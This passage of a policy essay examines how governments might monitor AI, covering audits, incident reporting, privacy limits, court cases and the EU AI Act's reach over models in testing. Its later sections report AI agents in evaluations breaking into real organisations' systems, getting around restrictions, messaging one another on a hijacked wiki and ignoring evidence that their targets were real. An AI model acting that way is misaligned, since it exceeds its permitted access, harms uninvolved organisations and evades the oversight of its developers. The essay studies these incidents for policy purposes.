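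Inspection and audit come later, when the product is in use. A regulator with legal powers can read a company's internal policies and test the product on different groups of people, but independent auditors struggle to do this. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey in which auditors named companies' reluctance and weak enforcement as their largest barriers, and non-disclosure agreements often stop them from publishing what they find.

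An inspector could test Magic Notes on recordings of people with strong accents and count the errors. She might still not learn whether the speech model, OpenAI's language model or Beam's own software caused them, because developers do not have to give their evaluation results to companies like Beam. Inspectors could examine only a fraction of the products in use, so they would have to choose the riskiest.

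A duty to report incidents covers more products at less cost to the regulator, because companies have to come forward. European data protection law already requires them to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours. Reports of AI failures could show that a problem recurs, although companies that fear fines or bad publicity may not send them. Authorities can also learn about a general-purpose model only from reports that name the model and its version. The Newcastle record names only OpenAI, so an authority could not use a report based on it to tell whether a fault affected one version or all of them.

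An ombudsman investigates complaints from the public, so can learn of harms that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. In 2018 the Swedish Equality Ombudsman examined how a state-owned bank's algorithm calculated credit risk for people over 60, and the bank changed its rules. But people complain only if they suspect something went wrong. The Newcastle resident hears about the recording at the start of her meeting, whereas a job applicant may never learn that a model ranked his CV last. Existing ombudsmen have also found automated decisions difficult to examine. A new office would be expensive, since the budgets of the large British schemes run from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million.

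All these tools work best when a product clearly belongs to a sector. Someone who describes their symptoms to ChatGPT at home is using a general-purpose chatbot, which health regulators may have no reason to inspect. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that foundation models could fall into gaps between regulators' responsibilities in this way.

### What made drug monitoring work

Advocates of monitoring use often point to medicine, where regulators keep watching products after approving them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA does this for high-risk medical devices. Every device carries a unique identifier, so investigators can trace a report of harm back to the product. The FDA keeps a database of adverse events, checks safety data every six to twelve months and can recall a device. It can also inspect a company's records and, in some cases, its internal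 emails. Since developers must prove that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it, they have an interest in explaining it to the regulator.

The FDA acquired these powers over more than a century, often after disasters. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required new drugs to be reviewed before they went on sale. By 2022 the agency employed about 18,000 people. An AI authority that copied only the database would still lack the identifiers, the legal powers and the staff, which are harder to put in place.

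AI only partly meets the conditions that make the FDA's system work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a drug has a stable and well-defined chemical composition, while AI systems change over time and depend on their context. Two reports about the same AI product, one from March and one from June, may therefore concern different models. Version numbers would solve part of this problem, but only if product companies disclosed them. Cursor, for example, did not mention that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi.

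Drug monitoring also depends on people trained to notice harm. Stein and colleagues note that the FDA links effects across the population to the observations of individual doctors. Hospitals could do something similar for AI. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a common record, MedLog, that would let analysts connect each use of an AI system with the patient's outcome. But *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that organisations may store their data separately, which would limit monitoring across them. Outside medicine, most users have no equivalent of a doctor who examines them and knows where to send a report.

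*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that regulators run a reporting system for AI similar to the American and European databases of adverse drug reactions, because the organisation using a model may itself have something to hide. Such a system has to pick out a few severe cases from a very large number of minor ones.

A faulty AI model is easier to recall than a faulty drug, at least while the developer controls the copies. The developer can replace the model at once, while a drug company has to recover packets from pharmacies and people's homes.

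Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. These tools have a stated medical purpose and fall under one of the world's most powerful product regulators, so it would be optimistic to expect better from a general chatbot. The FDA's approach can also miss harms that build up across a population. *Safe before sale* gives the example of software that estimated patients' needs from past spending on their care and so systematically misjudged those of Black patients. Monitoring a single device may not reveal such an error.

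### What made accident investigation work

Stein and colleagues cite research finding that monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths across different modes of transport, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that investigations help most where somebody has the money and authority to act on them. Similarly, they write that incident reporting in hospitals works best when a report leads to standard corrective action.

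Transport investigators also have an easier starting point, because they know when and where a crash happened and which vehicle was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms cause. When a transport product fails, people can usually trace the harm to it, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Even so, standards took more than a century to develop, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

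They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A false sentence in a resident's care file is quite like a crash, because an investigator can compare it with the recording if Beam hasn't yet deleted the audio. If social workers gradually lost the habit of writing their own assessments, there would be no single event to investigate. An authority could detect that kind of change only by measuring the same thing for years, preferably starting before the tools arrived. Accident boards are therefore a good model for investigating sudden, traceable failures, but they don't help much with the slow effects that first drew many people to monitoring use.

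### Many regulators and few developers

If sector regulators each questioned the same few developers, they would waste their own time and the developers' with overlapping demands. Worse, they might all fail to recognise a fault common to every sector.

Suppose an update causes a model to drop the word "not" from one summary in 100,000. A council finds a care note that wrongly says a resident is suicidal, and an insurer finds a claim that wrongly says the driver had been drinking. Each regulator sees only one or two odd cases and blames the product involved. Someone who saw all the reports together might suspect the underlying model within a week.

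Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that when many applications use one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They conclude that policy should encourage more variety in models. But until that variety exists, their example is also a reason to compare reports across sectors.

Defenders of sector regulation reply that a report means little to someone who does not know the sector. An omission that hardly matters in meeting minutes could kill a patient if it were in a list of allergies. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of automated diagnosis. Britain's medicines regulator and the Care Quality Commission already deal with makers of diagnostic devices and know how hospitals use them. They are therefore better placed than a central office to gather information about new AI tools and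 explain it to ministers.

Sector regulators can also act without waiting for anybody to fix the model. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. The response included circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price movements. These protect the market whichever company wrote the trading software, and to introduce them regulators needed more knowledge of markets than of the algorithms.

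Narayanan and Kapoor go further and favour a diverse set of regulators, ideally with some competition among them, over a single regulator. But a year later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they admit that their approach needs many decision-makers to work well together, and that the US federal government is not known for this. This weakens their case more than it would weaken the case for monitoring developers, because one competent office could do most of that monitoring. A health regulator should read reports from hospitals because it understands hospitals, but that expertise doesn't help it find out that an insurance regulator has just received the same kind of report. This is partly why the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a central body.

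## The case for limiting what governments collect

A central body that compared reports from hospitals, insurers and councils could find a fault in a model they all use. It would also gather private information about millions of people, along with the secrets of every large developer. Civil-liberties groups, business associations and supporters of private oversight want governments to collect much less. Few of them oppose all oversight, but they want an authority to justify each piece of information before asking for it, because a later government, or a thief, may use it for a different purpose.

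### When monitoring a model means monitoring people

An official who reads a chatbot's answer to a question about depression also reads the question. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion service whose users talk with invented characters, Kentucky describes technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

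A government that starts by collecting harmless statistics could end up collecting users' conversations. Suppose hosts report how many requests concern health, and an official doubts that they sort the requests correctly. Unless she trusts software to check the sorting, she needs to read a sample. The sample will contain admissions of drug use and perhaps of more serious crimes, and the police may ask for it. People who expect this may stop asking chatbots about illness or debt, even if officials never read any conversations.

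Searching for dangerous users would expose the conversations of many innocent people. Suppose hosts screen a billion conversations a month for planned attacks, and a thousand of them contain real plans. A filter that catches 90% of the real plans and wrongly flags one in a thousand other conversations would produce 900 correct warnings and about a million false ones. For each real plan caught, somebody would have to read more than a thousand innocent conversations.

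### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its business. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that state attorneys general found the proposed sale included chats in which users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters, and others in which characters had drawn children into explicit sexual exchanges. The sale also included profiles, IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. The company presumably created those scores to keep people safe, but a buyer could use them as a list of vulnerable people.

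Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C. first asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and the judge encouraged an appointment without requiring one. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale itself. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, notes that the buyer would not have to delete data when users asked.

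The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the bidder only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the service, that adults' chats will transfer so that adults can keep using their accounts, and that no data from under-18s' accounts will transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

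Here a private company collected the chats, and state officials defended the users. No government misused the data. But the dispute shows that a promise about data can become weak when the holder changes or runs out of money, and control of governments changes too. If a monitoring law made hosts keep conversations longer so that inspectors could read them, every host would have more data to lose, leak or sell.

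### Files worth stealing

A developer's records contain less about individuals, but competitors would pay well for them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told a federal court that a California law requiring public summaries of training data would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Those summaries are short and general, and a rival could learn far more from a full technical file, which would include the methods for selecting and cleaning data.

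Some of the information would also be dangerous if it leaked. The training run reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed would include the results of weapons tests and the location of the chips. A hostile state could learn from them which model to steal and which data centre to attack. Governments do lose sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. If ten countries required the same report, a thief could target the country with the worst security.

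### Cost and dependence on the companies

Reporting costs are hardest on small firms because much of the work is the same whatever the firm's size. If a yearly report takes $50,000 of staff time, it costs a company with $500 million in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but costs a start-up with $1 million in revenue 5%. Compute thresholds spare most small developers but don't help the thousands of small companies that build products on other firms' models, so this objection applies more to monitoring how models are used than to monitoring developers.

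Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. So can relying on the industry for knowledge. Bronwyn Howell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that regulated firms always know more than their regulators. In AI, the authority also competes with developers for scarce specialists. Officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid conflict with it, and those who have just left one may share its assumptions.

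Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, also doubts that the paperwork would contain what matters. She counts 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act, but finds "uncertainty" only in the sense of legal uncertainty. A developer can document a risk it has identified and measured, but not an ability that nobody has thought of, so an authority with a complete file may feel safer than it should. This is a good argument against relying on paperwork, but it also gives governments a reason to keep collecting evidence after release, when unexpected abilities appear.

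### What the law already limits

EU data protection law requires an authority to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to take no more than it needs and not to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Health data have extra protection. The AI Office would therefore struggle to justify demanding a month of raw conversations just to see what they contained. The law does not cover anonymous statistics or national security.

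The United States has no general privacy law of this kind, but its Constitution limits official searches of business records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review a request before they complied. A law giving officials the same access to a host's logs would probably meet the same objection.

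Trade secrets can also count as property. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing that officials might disclose them. A monitoring law is therefore legally safer if it states in advance who will see the information companies submit.

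Free speech is a separate obstacle. When an American government makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, and courts apply one of three tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
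| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

The leading AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish the general sources and approximate size of their training data and say whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, which remains in force. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He also warned that xAI might still win as the case developed. The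 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The same appeals court has blocked a Californian law that made social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked one that required online services to assess their products' risks to children, even though the assessments were to be confidential. But it upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more comfortable with facts about how a product works than with disclosures that make a company condemn its own product. If so, courts would be less likely to block a law requiring developers to state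 their training compute than one requiring their opinion on the harm their models might do to society.

### When the monitor is also a customer

A government may want to buy a developer's models as well as monitor them. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of War under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

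Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

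On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the law required bad intent. The majority held that a company's conduct matters, not its motives, as the technology industry association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion.

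The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic supported regulation. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they contradict each other on the government's motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

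The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions on Claude because its own staff used the model, so the dispute did not begin with a monitoring report. But a developer's safety file also describes what its model refuses to do. If one department can exclude a supplier over its model's refusals, developers have a reason to be less candid in the files they write for other departments. The American Civil Liberties Union and several industry associations often disagree about regulating companies, but all of them backed Anthropic in the appeals court.

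The government also had real difficulty evaluating AI models, which its lawyers told Lin are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot assess them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026). Independent tests of when Claude refused military tasks might have reduced that uncertainty, but they could not have settled the disagreement over what the military should be allowed to do.

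### Private auditors in place of officials

If governments cannot be trusted with the files, private regulators could review them instead. Jack Clark, who had earlier proposed government monitoring with Whittlestone, set out one such plan with Gillian Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government licenses these regulators to achieve outcomes it chooses, and developers must hire one of them. The regulators compete to find better methods, while the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences. Dean Ball, who also argued for regulating developers as companies, has proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits.

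Under such a scheme, an auditor could work on the developer's own computers, read its training records and test results, and question its staff. The authority would receive only conclusions, such as whether the compute figure was correct. An auditor at Beam could compare a sample of Newcastle recordings with the finished notes and report the error rate, without any resident's words leaving the company. Financial auditors already do something similar when they read a company's ledgers and publish an opinion on its accounts.

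Critics question whether an auditor can be independent when the developer chooses and pays it. With so few leading developers, an auditor might have four clients and lose a quarter of its income by offending one.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are hired affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that pollution auditors chosen and paid by factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

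An AI authority could copy all of this by assigning the auditors, paying them from a levy on developers and rechecking a sample of their work. But to recheck anything, it would need staff who understood the original records and had some access to them. Conclusions alone would also not help it much in tracing a fault through several products, because it would need comparable figures from each. Private auditors can reduce how much officials see, but they cannot fully replace official access.

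### How supporters of monitoring reply

Supporters of monitoring point out that statistical offices already hold confidential data about businesses. In the United States, agencies that collect data under the law on confidential statistics cannot use it to take action against a company, and an employee who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Outside researchers who need detailed records work in secure facilities, where staff check their results before anything leaves. Officials could inspect a developer's file under similar conditions and leave with only the figures they needed to compare one year with the next.

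Publishing only totals protects users better than it protects companies. Suppose two hosts handle all the health requests in a country, 60 million for one and 40 million for the other. A published total of 100 million reveals nothing about any patient, but each host can subtract its own figure and learn its rival's. Statistical offices withhold such numbers or combine them with others. In an industry with so few hosts, an authority would often have to keep the detailed figures confidential and publish only broad ranges.

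Opponents can answer that a legislature may remove legal limits on secondary use when they matter most. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of American census records, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington, D.C. Legal limits cannot rule out a repeat. The safest protection is not to collect names or conversations, and governments can count requests by sector without them.

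A strict ban on secondary use would also hinder enforcement. If officials learned from a confidential statistical return that a developer had understated its training compute, they could not use the return to fine it. One solution is for a statistical office to collect figures on use under such a ban, while the AI Office requests developers' files under its enforcement powers. The law could then forbid both offices from sharing company files with departments that buy AI, so that a developer could describe what its model refuses to do without risking a government contract.

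## Does serious risk begin before a model is released?

A government that monitors AI models has to decide when to start. If models do harm only when customers use them, officials can wait for release and then gather figures on use, but they need to start earlier if a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it inside the company. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted early oversight partly because somebody might steal or leak a dangerous model. In 2026 models that nobody had stolen broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations during testing.

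### Break-ins during training and testing

These cases involve AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. To learn what a criminal could do with a model, developers have agents attack fictional targets in environments that are meant to be sealed. In 2026, several of these environments were found not to be sealed.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received a security alert about its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)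 says the company's agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out both warnings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

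*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed Brussels before their incidents became public. If so, the EU's AI Office learned of OpenAI's role from the company itself, at most a day or so before the public did and after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

Two other OpenAI cases stayed hidden for longer. In May, OpenAI's agents entered RubyGems, a public software registry. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement in September, when independent security researchers published their evidence. It says the agents carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim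 that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that by 18 September the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal report.

Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this case either. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that a report had arrived. His confirmation seems the better evidence, though he would not say when OpenAI had sent the report.

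On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. By the next day it had found three in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

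Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, three days after the company notified the three organisations. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR and disclosed on 9 September. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

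Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An authority that ended its review in July would have recorded little beyond a misconfigured test.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Governments are not always told promptly, even when they are the victims. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that one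 of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and sent the message to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

A government learned of a model's unauthorised actions fastest when it ran the test itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

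### How much the break-ins prove

None of these events killed anyone, and Fischer and Presta note that most exposed no personal data. A sceptic could call them ordinary security failures. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if its partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on a model's surroundings, since the same models on a sealed computer would have harmed nobody.

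But the developer and its partners had chosen those surroundings, and no customer was involved. If a model's danger depends on its surroundings, an authority has as much reason to inspect a developer's test environment as a hospital where the model is used. It would need to know which machines can reach the internet and who reads the alerts. A notification about training compute doesn't include this information, and a survey of customers could not supply it.

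A model can be safer in one respect after release, because developers remove some safeguards before cybersecurity tests to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three main incidents in its own tests, where the models ran without those filters.

OpenAI's case also shows that risky behaviour can begin before anyone runs a formal test. Its agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during a training run, and reached the internet two weeks later. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. An authority that waited for OpenAI's finished evaluation report would have received it after this behaviour had emerged.

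### A dangerous discovery by unreleased models

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms publicly, and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

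Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the United States. According to The Record, the agency confirmed that the weaknesses were new and concerned algorithms now in use, and it too saw no immediate threat.

The danger in this case comes from what the companies now know, because a thief who obtained their methods could use them against systems that still rely on the old algorithms. Monitoring customers could not have warned anyone, since the models had no customers. No agent escaped and nobody suffered a loss, so the discovery would fit badly into an incident report, which describes harm that has happened or nearly happened. A law meant to cover such cases would have to require reports of dangerous abilities and findings as well as accidents.

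The order in which governments heard the warning also matters. Both companies are American, and they warned the US government. An ally that relies on the same cryptography had to wait for the US government to pass the warning on, and a country on worse terms with the US might have learned of it from the press.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The dispute over the AI Act is about the wording of Article 2. One paragraph excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Another excludes models that companies develop and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers conclude the Commission has no power over incidents during testing.

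The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers have duties for each of the most advanced models "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest part of a training run. Article 55 supports the Commission because it requires these developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" would add very little if developers could ignore risks that arose before release. The duty to notify the Commission about training compute can also begin before a model is finished.

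Article 55 applies to providers, which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market or put a system into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. The hardest example is OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI (2026) calls an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

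A middle reading makes sense of both articles. A developer could have no duties for a model that never goes on sale, but once it releases a model, its duties would also cover how it developed and tested that model. The three readings lead to different results:

| Situation | Duties begin at release | Duties reach back after release | Duties begin with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks an outside company in a test and goes on sale later | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
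| A model attacks an outside company and never goes on sale | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A model already on sale attacks an outside company in a later test | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The last row matters for the Hugging Face break-in because it involved a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the prototype. Sol copied some private data from the platform. In its statement, OpenAI distinguishes Sol from the "pre-release" prototype. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, an exclusion for tests before release would not cover its part in the break-in, even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI.

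The prototype might also fall within the Act if OpenAI made it from the same pre-training run as a model it sells. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so the Commission could argue that the prototype was already on the market in another form. OpenAI says the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but two models can be equally large without sharing a training run.

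Other arguments for and against coverage look weaker. Article 2 denies the exclusion to testing "in real world conditions", but the attack on Hugging Face's servers is hard to count as such testing, even though it happened in the real world. The Act defines the term as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and this was an accidental escape. The argument against coverage relies on the exemption for scientific research, which applies only if research is the "sole" purpose. OpenAI says it runs such evaluations partly to decide which safeguards its products need, so it would struggle to meet that condition.

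Even where the Act applies, a developer has to report only "serious incidents", which are limited to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside this list. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack but that developers may not have to report future ones. The wiki case shows why, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

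The middle reading seems the most natural because it gives effect to the word "development" without turning every laboratory experiment into a regulated product. Unfortunately, two identical attacks would then have different legal consequences depending on whether the developer later sold the model, even though the sale would make no difference to the organisation under attack.

A bill in the US Congress makes a similar distinction. Two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only for a short list of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It could therefore exclude the attack its sponsors cited, because that attack happened during a structured test.

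### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months after testing ends, and may even use it to design the next one. This internal use falls between the two stages that governments usually monitor, and outsiders usually have no record of it.

The AI Act still covers internal use that is essential to a product for others. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the Act. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write most of its chatbot's code could hardly claim that the model was inessential to that product. The developer would have a better case for exemption if the model only helped to design its own successor. Yet Andrš cites this use of AI to create new AI systems as a reason why it is especially important to settle whether the Act covers internal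 use.

A developer may learn some things about a model only by using it internally, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute explains that long tasks on networked computers are hard to reproduce in a short test. It still considers tests before release necessary, but would rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

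Linch proposes in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that companies be required to log everything an untested model does, admit outside auditors and report serious incidents in internal use. Logging may be the most useful of these measures, because investigators can search the logs again when they have a better question. Anthropic found its January case seven months later only because it had kept the records. The logs would contain few private conversations but many trade secrets, so officials might inspect them on the developer's premises.

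California already collects a little of this information. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Officials could learn from a summary that a developer had considered the possibility of an escape, but they probably wouldn't learn that agents had reached the internet a few days earlier.

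### How well tests predict what happens later

If tests before release accurately predicted a model's effects, a government could rely on them and collect much less information afterwards. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments that compare a model's test results with what people manage to do with its help.

Language models already scored well on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on practical tasks chosen to represent the work of producing a virus.

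The language models made no statistically significant difference to how many participants completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, and a figure below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

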